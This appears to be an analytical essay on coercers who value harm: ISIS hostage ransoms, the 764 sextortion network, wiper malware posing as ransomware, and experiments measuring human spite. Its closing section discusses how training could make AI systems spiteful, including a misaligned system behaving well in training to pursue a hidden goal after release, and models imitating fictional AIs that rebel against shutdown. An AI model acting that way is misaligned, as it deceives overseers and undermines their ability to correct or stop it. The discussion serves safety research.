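The jihadist group Islamic State wanted ransoms and also used killings as propaganda. One of its jailers, El Shafee Elsheikh, later stood trial in the United States over a scheme involving 26 hostages in Syria. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts ISIS ‘Beatle’ for Role in Hostage-Taking Scheme*, the evidence showed that the jailers mistreated hostages partly to make families and governments pay large ransoms and agree to other terms. Between August and October 2014, the group released videos of its killings of the American journalists James Foley and Steven Sotloff and the Britons David Haines and Alan Henning. Further videos showed that it had killed a third American, Peter Kassig, and two Japanese hostages.

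Many of their fellow hostages had already gone home. Four French and two Spanish journalists left in the spring of 2014 after their governments paid through intermediaries, according to the Pulitzer Center. Ferran and Keneally of ABC News reported ransoms of $2 million to $3 million each for several Europeans. The Atlantic Council cited a New York Times report that ransoms averaged $2.5 million for at least 12 hostages. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) counts 16 continental Europeans whom the group held in Syria, 14 of whom it released. The group murdered three of its four American hostages there, and the fourth, Kayla Mueller, died in captivity.

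*Held Hostage* (Loertscher and Milton, 2015) describes two hostages whose cases come close to a controlled comparison. Kidnappers took Haines and Federico Motka, both aid workers, together in March 2013, and the group held them in the same prison. The group released Motka, an Italian, in May 2014 and killed Haines, who was British, four months later. According to news reports, Italy has at times paid ransoms or exchanged prisoners, while Britain says it does not pay.

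So paying often worked, even though the group also gained from killing. By September 2014, according to New America, more than nine in ten Americans had heard of the murders. Ransoms were a minor source of the group's income. The University of Wollongong's *Four Myths About Ransoms* mentions reports that it raised some $45 million from them, but New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* estimates that ransoms made up no more than 4 percent of its 2014 income.

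One set of preferences can explain both the killings and the releases. Suppose the group valued the publicity from a killing at $1 million. Killing a Spaniard whose government would pay $2.5 million would leave it $1.5 million worse off than taking the ransom. Killing an American whose government would never pay would cost it almost nothing. It would therefore free the Spaniard and kill the American. For such a group, a refusal policy removes the main cost of killing, the lost ransom.

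But an American's death may have been worth far more to the group than a Spaniard's, in which case no realistic ransom would have saved Foley. The group demanded €100 million for him. Bergen (2014) thought this was never a serious demand, because jihadist groups had typically received no more than several million dollars for a hostage. Rukmini Callimachi, who covered the ransoms for the New York Times, told the radio station WFDD that the figure was insane, but that kidnappers usually open with a crazy figure and then come down. The United States refused to pay and attempted a rescue (The Christian Science Monitor, *Foley captors' ransom demand revives debate over US no-pay policy*), so nobody found out what the group would have accepted.

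The timing also complicates the comparison. The six journalists left in the spring, but the videos of Western hostages' deaths began in August, after American air strikes on the group in Iraq. The World's *They'll never admit it, but many countries pay ransoms* (2014) describes Foley's killing as revenge for those strikes. If revenge was the main motive, a ransom might have saved him in April but would probably have failed by August.

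The group may also have used some deaths to put pressure on other governments. In April 2014, its jailers forced European hostages to watch the killing of a Syrian prisoner, then sent them back to the prison they shared with the American and British hostages. This resembles the case in which Alice ruins Bob so that Carol will pay, except that the group would get publicity from the killings even if no government ever paid.

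In Loertscher and Milton's wider figures, hostages from countries with a reputation for paying also fared better. Their database covers 1,485 citizens of OECD countries whom non-state groups kidnapped abroad between 2001 and mid-2015. Jihadist groups held 399 of them.

| Nationality of jihadists' hostages | Captors released | Captors killed |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 81% | 7% |
| French | 69% | Just over 15% |
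| German | 50% | 0% |
| British | 24% | 32% |
| American | 16–18% | 47% |

Rescues, escapes, other deaths and unknown outcomes make up the rest.

American hostages differ from others in more than ransom policy. At least seven of the hostages whom Islamic State's predecessors killed were members of the U.S. military, and Loertscher and Milton doubt that the group would release any Western soldier. The share of hostages killed also depends heavily on which cases one counts. Islamic State and its predecessors killed 45 percent of their Western hostages if one leaves out a few unusually large kidnappings, but only 18 percent if one includes the 77 Turkish citizens whom the group captured and released in 2014.

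In 2010, France decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. New America reports that 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths in its database came after that decision. But five of those 12 died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for raids, so the change in ransom policy may explain only part of the increase. France also kept paying some ransoms, including to Islamic State.

There is little sign that refusing to pay ransoms kept kidnappers from taking Americans. New America counts 225 American hostages since 2001, against 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons, and finds no clear link between nationality counts and ransom policy. The counts don't adjust for how many people of each nationality were working in dangerous places. But Loertscher and Milton found that many kidnappers seized whichever Westerner was at hand, perhaps without knowing the person's nationality. One government's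 refusal can't deter a kidnapper who doesn't yet know which government he will be dealing with, though it might deter him if all of them consistently refused.

After capturing a Jordanian pilot, Muath al-Kasasbeh, the group demanded that Jordan free an al-Qaeda prisoner. According to later reports, it had killed the pilot weeks before making the demand. If the reports are true, Jordan could not have saved him by agreeing, and Loertscher and Milton infer that the group wanted to embarrass Jordan and create conflict there. A government therefore could not rely on the group's record of freeing hostages for money and needed fresh proof that its own citizen was alive.

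### Coercion for cruelty and status

Online networks, including one known as 764, target children and other vulnerable people, and meeting their demands itself harms the victim. They have much less to offer in return for compliance than a kidnapper, who can release a hostage. The FBI warned in March 2025 of a sharp increase in the networks' activity.

The FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to the violent online network 764 (Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'*). In February 2026, The Washington Times reported that the FBI was investigating more than 350 people and that all 56 of its field offices were involved. Because the first figure counts investigations and the second counts people, they don't give a rate of growth. *Prosecuting 764*, a study of American federal charges by Rottweiler, Harms and colleagues,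 describes 764 as a "nihilistic violent extremist" network and cites a March 2026 open letter in which the FBI again expressed concern about a sharp increase.

Members in these cases demand harmful acts rather than money and share the results with one another, which suggests that they want the victim's suffering, status among their peers, or both. It is harder to tell which matters more to any one member. Someone who only wants status might stop if the audience disappeared, but a sadist would not.

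In these networks, complying tends to make the victim's position worse because each concession gives the coercer more to threaten with. International Business Times UK's *FBI Sounds Alarm* reports that members use what they have obtained from victims to press them for more. Bob, by contrast, could make himself safe from spiteful Alice by handing over so much money that she had little left to destroy.

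Suppose Alice could do Bob $1,000 of damage by revealing a secret. She demands something that costs him $500 and also lets her do another $500 of damage later. Complying looks cheaper than exposure, so he complies. She can now threaten him with $1,500 of damage, so he has even more reason to comply with her next demand. After three such demands, he has lost $1,500, and she can still do him $2,500 of damage. If he had refused at the start, he would have lost at most $1,000.

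Refusal can also limit the harm here, even if it deters nobody. Alice can press her button whatever Bob does, but these networks need the victim's cooperation for much of the harm they want, and a victim who refuses gives them nothing new. Refusing still carries risks, since members can use what they already have, and the FBI letter describes attempts to intimidate victims into complying. A victim is safer refusing with help than alone, because telling a parent or another trusted adult, and the police, weakens the threat of exposure and brings in people who can act against the coercer.

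### Ransomware that cannot give the files back

Ordinary ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and its operators then sell a way to decrypt them. The damage comes before the demand, so the operators are offering to repair harm rather than promising to refrain from it. Whether to pay depends first on whether they can restore the files.

In June 2017, malware known as NotPetya spread around the world from a Ukrainian tax accounting program. It demanded a ransom in Bitcoin and gave each victim an identification code to use when paying. In working ransomware, the operators can use such a code to recover the victim's decryption key. Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* found that NotPetya's codes were random data, so the attackers could not use them to recover a key. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, also thought recovery unlikely even if the attackers received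 the code.

The security researcher Matt Suiche reached the same conclusion by studying what the program did to the disk. According to ITWeb, he found that a 2016 version could undo its changes, while the 2017 version overwrote data without saving it anywhere. Suiche's *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* distinguishes wipers, which are meant to destroy, from ransomware, which is meant to make money.

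MITRE ATT&CK's *NotPetya* (2019) attributes the NotPetya attack to Sandworm Team, a hacking group with links to Russian military intelligence, and states that the attackers never intended the data to be recoverable. Victims lost their data even if they paid the ransom. Suiche thought the ransom demand was a lure to control the media narrative. If so, it helped the attackers by making sabotage look like ordinary crime, whether or not anybody paid.

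Attackers used similarly disguised software against Ukraine in 2022. ITPro's *Microsoft warns full scope of Ukraine cyber attacks ‘not fully realised’* reports that Microsoft concluded the software was meant to make computers inoperable, not to collect ransoms, and that it gave victims no way to recover their data.

Microsoft's *GigaWiper* (2026) describes a newer example, which the company first saw in October 2025. GigaWiper gives attackers remote control of a computer and several ways to destroy its contents. One of these imitates ransomware by encrypting files with a random key that it never saves. Microsoft concludes that the attackers cannot decrypt the files and apparently do not intend to. Incompetence is an unlikely explanation, because another command in the same program can save its key and decrypt files. The imitation also leaves no ransom note, so the victim receives no demand.

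Unrecoverable files don't prove that the attackers wanted destruction. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) examined ransomware whose operators recruit partners, run a negotiation platform and appear to want money. Because of a coding error, the ransomware discards three of the four values needed to decrypt any file larger than 128 kilobytes, which includes most important business files. The operators therefore can't restore those files, even for victims who pay. Computer Weekly describes a comparable flaw in ransomware called Sicarii, which discards its own private key.

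A victim of VECT has as little reason to pay to recover large files as a victim of NotPetya. But if every victim refused to pay, VECT's operators would earn nothing and would have a reason to fix their software or give up, while NotPetya's makers would still have done the damage they wanted.

Some groups seem to want both money and destruction. In March 2026, Fortune reported that hackers had locked an American health care company out of its network, using a tool that U.S. authorities have linked to Iran, and had never demanded a ransom. The Record named the group as Pay2Key. Researchers at the security firm Halcyon said the group doesn't always seem to put financial gain ahead of destruction, though one of them questioned what the motive was in this case. Pay2Key has also taken more than $8 million in ransoms linked to 170 victims since July 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Iran-Linked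 Pay2Key Ransomware Group Re-Emerges*, which treats the connection with Iran as uncertain. Even if Pay2Key restores files for victims who pay, that would be poor evidence of how it would act in an attack with a different motive.

Fortune also reports that Handala, a group that supports Iran, claimed responsibility for hacking the medical technology company Stryker and said it was retaliating for suspected American strikes that had killed Iranian schoolchildren. If that was the real reason, the grudge came before any demand, so a reputation for never paying ransoms would not have protected the company.

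### Cases that nobody records

These episodes can't show what share of coercers want harm for its own sake, and the available records probably make refusal look less effective than it is. Hostage databases include cases where refusal failed, but they omit kidnappings that someone never attempted because he expected no ransom. Likewise, a teenager who blocks a stranger's first message may never tell anyone about it.

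Coercers who want publicity are also easier to find than coercers who want money. A group that kills for attention publicizes the killing, while kidnappers who collect ransoms and the governments that pay them often prefer secrecy. Loertscher and Milton considered data on ransoms to terrorist groups so unreliable that they made little effort to collect them. They also left out people who had disappeared without evidence of a kidnapping and studied only Westerners, although the overwhelming majority of kidnappings are domestic. Even for Westerners, the four databases they started from supplied only 664 of their 1,485 names, and they had to find the rest elsewhere.

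Records of cyberattacks have similar gaps. Security researchers have more reason to write about unusual software than about routine extortion, and a company that pays and gets its files back has little reason to tell anyone.

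## How common spite, sadism and vengefulness are in people

Famous cases are a poor guide to how many people would like to hurt others, because they feature people who did conspicuous damage. Experiments avoid part of this problem, since researchers record what every participant does, including those who harm nobody. In the simplest designs, people can pay to destroy someone else's money. If a participant pays 20 cents to destroy a stranger's dollar only out of spite, their spite weight towards the stranger is at least 0.2. The threshold for Alice's button was 0.05, or five cents per dollar.

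### Paying to destroy a stranger's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, ran such an experiment with 116 people, mostly students, at Warwick University. Participants sat in groups of four, hidden from one another by screens, and won or lost money in ten rounds of betting. Two of the four also received bigger stakes and a large gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. By the end of the betting, the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6. All four could then pay to destroy the others' winnings, at 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence per pound destroyed, depending on the session.

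Of the participants, 62.5 percent destroyed some of the others' money, and the average player lost almost half of what they had. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25 pence to deter people. At that price, participants destroyed less in total but were about as likely to destroy something as at the lower prices. Taken at face value, these results put most participants above Alice's threshold.

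But the players had reasons other than malice towards strangers. The poorer ones targeted undeserved gifts in particular, destroying roughly one extra unit for each unit another player had received this way. Favoured players expected this, and some destroyed other players' money first. One who did so wrote afterwards, "I knew I was going to be fried by the other players". In a later version by Zizzo, participants could destroy without any risk to their own money. They destroyed less and were more sensitive to the price.

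Abbink and Sadrieh designed the joy-of-destruction game to remove envy and unfairness as motives. In *The pleasure of being nasty* (2008), two players each receive some money and simultaneously decide how much of the other's to destroy, over several rounds. They neither gain nor lose money by destroying their partner's. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of these experiments, reports that players destroyed money only 8.5 percent of the time when they could see what their partners had done. The rate rose to almost 40 percent when some money also disappeared at random, so that players could not tell whether their partner had destroyed it.

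Harm was free, so even someone with a spite weight barely above zero would have had reason to cause it. Some participants may just have been bored. Müller and colleagues found that people destroyed less in a similar game when they had something else to do at the same time.

In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) let people pay 20 cents for each dollar of another player's money they destroyed. They played only once, so there was no earlier round to avenge. Ten percent of participants destroyed the money when it was clear who had done it, and 25.8 percent did when chance might have destroyed it anyway.

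Many of those who destroyed money seem to have acted out of fear, since 85.7 percent of them in the open version and 56.3 percent in the hidden version expected the other player to do the same to them. Without them, about 1.4 percent of all participants in the open version and about 11 percent in the hidden version paid to hurt someone they didn't expect to harm them. This may exclude some spiteful people too, since malicious people may expect malice from others.

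The open version is closer to an ordinary threat, because a threatener who makes a demand can't pass off the harm as bad luck. The hidden version is a better guide to sabotage that a victim might mistake for an accident.

Researchers can also remove the fear of being attacked by letting only one player do harm. Jeon and Mago report very mixed results from such experiments. In a game by Abbink and de Haan, players could pay to both wipe out a partner's earnings and disable the partner. The destruction rate was 77.8 percent when both players could strike, but nobody struck when only one could. Simunovic and colleagues found that about half of participants struck first in a two-sided game and 4 percent did in a one-sided game. But 15.5 percent of participants in a study by Kessler and colleagues harmed a player who could do nothing to them, as did 11.5 percent in an American online experiment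 by Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), though harm was free in that experiment.

People are also more willing to harm others when they decide as a group. *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlikova and colleagues, 2024) studied students, adolescents and representative samples of adults, more than 10,000 people in all. Jeon and Mago put the share who paid to harm someone at roughly 4 percent for people deciding alone and 13 percent for people deciding in a group. The main reason seems to be that no one member can be held responsible for a group's decision. When members had to justify their choices to one another, they did much less harm. A gang or an online network may therefore do harm that few of its members would do alone.

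*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people took about 30 percent of their opportunities to destroy others' income. This average is far too high as an estimate of unprovoked spite, because it includes experiments about envy, fear, competition and revenge. The analysis also helps answer two common doubts about the field. Participants were more destructive in field experiments than in laboratories, and there was no sign that journals favoured studies that found more destruction.

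### Levine's estimates

In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, Levine (1998) tried to work out how spite varies across a population, mainly using data from the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so someone who rejects an offer of $3 gives up $3 to make the proposer lose $7.

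Levine used 130 proposals from the last round of a ten-round experiment run in four countries. About 28 percent of proposers asked for around $5, 52 percent for about $6, and 20 percent for about $7 or more. The other players accepted every $5 demand, 82 percent of the $6 demands and 65 percent of the $7 demands. Levine assumed that these three demands came from altruistic, middling and spiteful people respectively.

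A fixed spite weight for each type does not fit the results. In Levine's model, the middle group must be indifferent between accepting and rejecting a $7 demand, which implies a spite weight of 3/7, or about 0.43. But people that spiteful would do better to demand $7 than the $6 they actually demanded. With their spite counted, demanding $7 would be worth $3.71 to them on average, and demanding $6 only $3.43.

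Levine therefore allowed people's attitudes to depend on what they think of the other player. Let *a* be a person's own disposition and *b* the other player's, with negative numbers for spite and positive ones for altruism. Each dollar the other player gets is then worth

(*a* + 0.45*b*)/1.45

to that person. Levine's estimates of *a* are −0.9 for the spiteful 20 percent, −0.22 for the middle 52 percent and 0.29 for the altruistic 28 percent. (The last figure comes from a different game, in which some players gave money away at the end.) Reversing the sign of the result gives the spite weight.

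| Type of person | Spite weight towards a spiteful person | Towards an average stranger | Towards an altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful (20%) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Middle (52%) | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Altruistic (28%) | 0.08 | −0.13 | −0.29 |

By these figures, 72 percent of people would press Alice's button to ruin an average stranger. The middle group would narrowly choose to ruin even a known altruist. The altruists would ruin anyone they knew to be spiteful.

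In a partial test, Levine's weights fitted earlier moves in the second game much better than the assumption that everyone is selfish, with average errors worth about 1.5 cents per player instead of 14.5. But the players had only a few dollars at stake, and Levine warned that the formula would be unsuitable for large sums. That warning applies to multiplying a weight of 0.22 by Bob's $10,000.

### Why everyday destruction is rarer

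Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, objects that if people were as spiteful as Levine's estimates suggest, there would be massive vandalism, since the police can't catch everyone. Scratching a parked car with a key takes a few seconds and can do hundreds of dollars of damage. Someone with a spite weight of 0.22 would get $110 worth of satisfaction from a $500 scratch, so they would do it wherever the risk of getting caught was low, but most people walk past thousands of cars without scratching any.

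Other experiments also contradict Levine's estimates. Rotemberg cites a 2002 study by Charness and Rabin in which 73 percent of participants gave up 100 units of their own money so that someone else could gain 400, which none of Levine's three types would do. In another choice, almost everyone preferred 20 for themselves and 80 for the other person to nothing for both, but the fifth of people Levine classes as spiteful would choose nothing for both.

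Rotemberg proposes that most people are mildly altruistic until someone seems too selfish, and then they get angry and enjoy hurting that person. A low offer in the ultimatum game provokes this anger. If this is right, Levine mostly measured how people feel about someone who has just treated them badly, and then applied the result to strangers in general. Rotemberg's explanation fits Blount's finding that people respond differently to an offer when a computer has picked it at random. But his model has to assume that some proposers like taking risks, and the evidence for that is mixed.

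Anger can't explain why some people paid to harm someone who had done nothing to them. Such behavior may be rare outside the laboratory because people usually feel guilt and shame when they harm others. Suppose Alice would pay $2,000 to avoid feeling guilty about ruining Bob. Including the guilt, pressing the button is as bad for her as losing $2,500, so her threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.25. A joy-of-destruction game removes much of the guilt and shame, because the victim is anonymous and loses only money that the experimenter has just handed out, and the instructions present destruction as a permitted move.

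Small changes in the setting can have large effects, which supports this explanation. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Blackwell and Diamond in which 22 percent of participants destroyed money, but none did if they had hugged beforehand. In rural Namibia, Vorlaufer found that the rate fell from 29.8 to 15.8 percent when people had to tell the experimenter in person what they had chosen. The rate was also lower, at 19.4 percent, when not even the experimenter could link choices to names, so more anonymity doesn't always make people nastier.

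Harsh conditions and hostile company seem to make people more spiteful. Prediger and colleagues compared herders in two culturally similar parts of southern Namibia. Where the grazing land was poor, 40 percent paid to destroy a neighbour's money, compared with 23 percent where it was better. Almås and colleagues (2025) found that people made more destructive choices in extreme heat. In eastern Slovakia, Bauer and colleagues found that adolescents who saw their peers harm someone were more than twice as likely to copy them when the victim was Roma as when the victim was from their own ethnic group. When the peers behaved peacefully, the discrimination almost disappeared.

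So spite weights above 0.05 could be common even though vandalism is rare, because in ordinary life hardly anyone's spite is strong enough to outweigh guilt, fear of punishment and lack of interest. Someone who has already decided to extort money from Bob has probably overcome some of these.

### Harm after a provocation

People are much more willing to pay to harm others when provoked. Dufwenberg and colleagues had 294 people each play 20 rounds of their game over $20, in which the second player can punish a grab by leaving both players with nothing. The cost of punishing varied from $1 to $5. The table gives results for the simpler of the game's two versions, with the price calculated from the amounts at stake.

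| Cost to the punisher | Loss to the grabber | Price per dollar destroyed | Grabs punished, no messages | Grabs punished, messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $19 | 5 cents | 65% | 50% |
| $2 | $18 | 11 cents | 48% | 50% |
| $3 | $17 | 18 cents | 38% | 31% |
| $4 | $16 | 25 cents | 23% | 24% |
| $5 | $15 | 33 cents | 8% | 20% |

At about the price of Alice's button, players took revenge at least half the time. This row's figure is the least certain, because few first players dared to grab when punishment was so cheap. The percentages also count decisions rather than players, so one irritable player can account for several acts of revenge.

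These players were defending a share, so their behavior is only loosely comparable to extortion. But a threatener may also feel cheated by a refusal, especially if they think the victim owes them something.

Second players punished about 30 percent of grabs whether or not they could send a message. But those who sent one punished more often after a threat. In the simpler game, they punished 43 percent of grabs that followed a threat and 18 percent that followed some other message. In a longer version, where the first player had to grab twice, the figures were 43 and 23 percent.

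Making a threat may have made players angrier when the other player ignored it, as Dufwenberg and colleagues' theory predicts. People who sent mostly threats did report slightly more anger afterwards. But players who already meant to punish a grab also had more reason to threaten punishment. The difference in punishment remains when the analysis allows for differences between individuals, though players may still have made threats only in the rounds where they felt like punishing.

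Comparing sessions with and without messages avoids this problem, because individual players did not choose whether they could send one. But the comparison is still hard to interpret, because messages deterred many grabs and those that remained may have been of a different kind. The players' plans before anyone moved are more informative. On average, second players in the simpler game put their chance of punishing a grab at 38 percent without messages and 45 percent after sending one. So talking beforehand probably makes people somewhat more vengeful, but by much less than the gap between 18 and 43 percent.

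People sometimes punish those who have treated them well. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had groups in 16 cities contribute to a common fund, and members could then pay to punish one another. In some cities, participants often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, while in others they hardly ever did. Some of this may be revenge by free riders, since generous contributors are often the ones who punish them. Jeon and Mago mention gaining status as another possible motive. Because the cities differed so much, figures from any one country may not apply to people in general.

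Revenge can also provoke more revenge. Karakostas and colleagues found the highest rates of harm in vendetta games, where two players take turns and can each pay to take from the other, leaving less for both. Players attacked at 60 percent of their opportunities, compared with 14 percent in games where people could punish free riders and then punish the punishers.

### What people report in surveys

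Surveys can cover worse harms than the loss of a few dollars, but respondents give up nothing by their answers. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, analyses a public dataset of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries who answered a 16-item questionnaire on "dark" personality traits. Almost 17 percent agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 percent said they would take a punch if it meant someone they disliked would get two.

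The second question nearly measures a spite weight. Anyone who would accept one punch to inflict two on someone has a weight of at least 0.5 towards that person, ten times Alice's threshold. But the question is about someone the respondent dislikes, and the first is about "some people", who could be war criminals or an abusive parent. The answers are better evidence of vengefulness and personal hatred than of a wish to hurt strangers. Also, someone who does not believe in hell gives up nothing by offering to go there.

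Careless answers can inflate such figures. On a five-point scale, a person who answers at random will agree two times in five, so random answers alone could produce the 17 percent only if more than 40 percent of respondents gave them. Even if about 4 percent of respondents were insincere, a possibility discussed in the essay, and all of them falsely agreed, about 13 percent of the rest would still have agreed sincerely. Carelessness is a bigger problem for rarer answers. If one respondent in ten answered at random, they would account for 2 percentage points of the 6.4 percent who strongly agreed with the statement about hell.

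People may also understate such feelings, even on an anonymous form, because they don't want to admit to them. According to the essay, this error matters more, and self-reports usually understate dark traits.

The essay also reports figures from DarkFactor.org, a website where more than two million people have taken versions of the questionnaire. About 3 percent scored as high as someone who agrees with every dark statement and disagrees with every kind one. Even a sample this large may not represent the general population, because people who choose to visit a site about dark personality may be unusually worried about themselves, unusually proud or just fond of personality tests.

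A survey of German households gives a better idea of ordinary vengefulness. In 2021, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how well the statement "I take revenge if I suffer a serious wrong" described them, and about 12 percent chose 5 or more.

The number of sadists is harder to estimate. Psychologists define everyday sadism as a tendency to enjoy causing or watching others' suffering, and they measure it on a continuous scale, so any percentage depends on the cutoff. In the 37,000-person dataset, about 12 percent disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, but some of them may not enjoy it either.

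The same distinction matters for psychopathy. A review of 16 samples by Sanz-García and colleagues, cited in the essay, puts its prevalence among adults at 4.5 percent, or 1.2 percent by a stricter checklist that gives more weight to criminal behavior. Psychopathy combines callousness with impulsiveness. Refusal deters a merely callous person, as it does ordinary Alice, but an impulsive person may make threats without thinking about how Bob will respond.

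Few studies compare people's questionnaire answers with the harm they actually do. Jeon and Mago describe the results on personality as mixed. Raihani and Deutchman found that people with higher scores for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) destroyed more of other people's money, while other researchers have linked destruction to openness to new experience and to an entrepreneurial outlook. Masclet and Rebière found that people destroyed only slightly less when the money was real than when it was hypothetical, so the gap between what people say and what they do may be small when the harm is small. Nobody has made the same comparison for harm as serious as ruining a person's life.

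### Rough shares by type of threatener

These figures measure different things, so they can't be combined into one estimate. The table gives a rough range for each type of threatener in the general population. The ranges come mostly from studies with small stakes or from questionnaires. In every row, the share of people who would carry out a serious threat for the same reason is probably much lower.

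| Type | Rough share | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Generally spiteful or sadistic | 0–15% | Harming a stranger who can't retaliate, for small sums |
| Vengeful over the refusal | 8–65% | Grabs that players punished, depending on the price |
| Vengeful over an earlier wrong | 12–21% | Agreement with statements about revenge or hurting disliked people |
| Hates a group | No general figure | Higher than for strangers where there is real hostility between groups |
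| Ignores the victim's policy | No direct figure | Psychopathy, at 1–5%, covers only some of the impulsive people |

The second row has the highest figures, but a known refusal policy can still deter most people in that row, unlike those in the first and third. Most people in the third row are a danger only to the few people they hold a grudge against, so Bob's own history matters more than the percentage.

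Hatred of a group depends on what kind of group it is. Simunovic and colleagues sorted participants into arbitrary groups and found no extra hostility towards outsiders. But when Chowdhury and colleagues told Americans about the other player's politics, both Democrats and Republicans became more destructive. Chuah and colleagues found that Indonesians who had lived through the civil conflict in Aceh were more likely to harm people, especially members of the other ethnic group.

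### Who gains power and who makes threats

Dark traits may be more common among the threateners who can do Bob most harm than in the general population. Those threateners are likely to have power, and some evidence suggests that people with dark traits seek power more than others do and sometimes get it.

*What is malevolence?* cites a 2019 study by Houston that found that people who scored high on sadism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism or narcissism had a stronger desire for power. Candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale of dark traits. Sanz-García and colleagues found a psychopathy rate of 12.9 percent in samples from certain professions, including managers and executives, which is nearly three times the rate in the general population.

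These findings are weak evidence that powerful people enjoy causing harm. Politicians differ from students in many ways, including age, and they rated themselves on only six questions. Traits such as charm, ambition and indifference to others could explain most of a manager's advantage without any enjoyment of suffering. Earlier studies linked sadism to a desire for dominance, but according to the essay, this link may only reflect other dark traits that tend to accompany sadism.

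Dark traits can also keep people from power. Psychopathy, especially its impulsive side, is more common among people who have been in prison or homeless. In a study by Babiak and colleagues, corporate professionals with psychopathic traits communicated well and sometimes impressed their superiors, but they managed people poorly and their subordinates rated them badly. A study of 1,526 people found only a weak link between narcissism and supervising others at work.

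The essay still argues that such people are more likely than others to gain and keep power, particularly in unstable times, citing the number of dictators who seem to have been sadistic. Most of the data come from Western democracies. Where rulers have to use terror to stay in office, sadists could be so strongly favored that their share of the population hardly matters. History supports the claim that sadists sometimes gain power, but a list of cruel dictators can't show how many equally cruel people failed to.

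There is even less evidence on who makes threats. In Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment, the players who sent more threats described themselves as readier to punish unfair offers and less inclined to think others mean well. They were also somewhat less altruistic. In the 37,000-person dataset, 14.5 percent strongly agreed that it is wise to keep track of information they could use against people later. This habit would be useful to a blackmailer, but blackmailers who only want money would have it too.

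Even a moderate tendency of this kind would make sadists much more common among threateners than among people in general. If 2 percent of people were sadists, and each was six times as likely as other people to threaten Bob, about 11 percent of his threateners would be sadists. That is slightly above the 10 percent at which paying everyone became cheaper for Bob than refusing everyone, provided that the sadists would keep their word. Nobody has measured how much likelier sadists are to make threats, and Bob's reputation for refusing would also change the proportion of sadists among his threateners.

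## Whether AI systems could come to value harm

If an AI system has preferences, they come from training, so it would want to harm people only if training had produced that desire. Macé and colleagues describe four ways this could happen unintentionally. They focus mainly on misaligned systems, which end up with goals their developers did not want.

### Four routes to spite

Training might favour spite because spite works as a commitment device, as it does for the spiteful manager whose rival cuts production. If AI systems train against one another and can tell which opponents will fight no matter how much they lose, the ones that really want to fight will win more concessions.

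Training can also reward spite directly, whether or not anybody notices it. Suppose developers train two systems on the same task and keep whichever scores higher. One system has 50 points and its rival has 52. The first system can take a one-point lead by gaining three points or by lowering its rival's score by three. It would even benefit from giving up two points to lower its rival's score by five, which would put it ahead by 48 to 47. If the developers instead rewarded each system for its own score, that move would only lose it two points. Keeping only the winner therefore favours a system that cares as much about its rival's losses as about its own gains, which is a spite weight of 1.

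This pressure weakens as the number of competitors grows. Suppose ten evenly matched systems compete and only the best survives. Gaining a point helps a system against all nine rivals. Taking a point from one rival helps only if that rival would have been the strongest of the nine, so it is worth about a ninth as much. The favoured spite weight towards any one rival is then about 0.11, still above the 0.05 at which Alice presses her button. It falls to 0.05 with 21 competitors. But an act that hurts every rival equally, such as slowing down a computer they all depend on, is worth as much as an equal gain, no matter how many rivals there are.

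Training that rewards harm may not make a system want harm for its own sake. The system could learn to want to win, and would then have no reason to hurt anyone after the contest. A system that had learned to want others to lose would get the same scores in training but would remain dangerous afterwards. Macé and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by selecting systems on absolute performance, rewarding them for helping others, and replacing games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

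AI systems could also come to value harm through imitation. If a person who demonstrates a task often retaliates without gaining anything by it, a vengeful system will copy those demonstrations well. Fiction may have a similar effect. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks models may repeat a science fiction pattern in which AIs rebel when someone tries to switch them off.

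Finally, a system may generalise badly from behaviour that was useful in training. Macé and colleagues imagine agents that cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. Since nobody betrays anybody, the agents never carry out the punishment, so training never corrects it for being far too harsh. The harshness appears only later, when somebody betrays one of them. A desire to punish wrongdoers may also be simpler to learn than how to calculate when punishment will deter.

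Macé and colleagues are not confident that developers can make a misaligned system less spiteful. They think it is worth trying because agents generally work to preserve their preferences, so early influence on those preferences could last. Whether developers have such influence depends on how a system's final goals form.

A system might start with crude motivations, such as harming agents that get in its way, and some of these might later develop into a coherent goal. Once it understands its situation, it may behave well in training so that it can pursue this goal after release. To prevent spite, developers would have to predict both which motivations their training produces and what those motivations become, and they may be unable to predict either. Alternatively, the early stages may hardly matter, and the final goal may depend on what training rewards and which solutions neural networks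 tend to find. Making training less adversarial would then help if the system adopted the training objective, but not if networks tend to become systems that only act as if they had.

### Malicious characters

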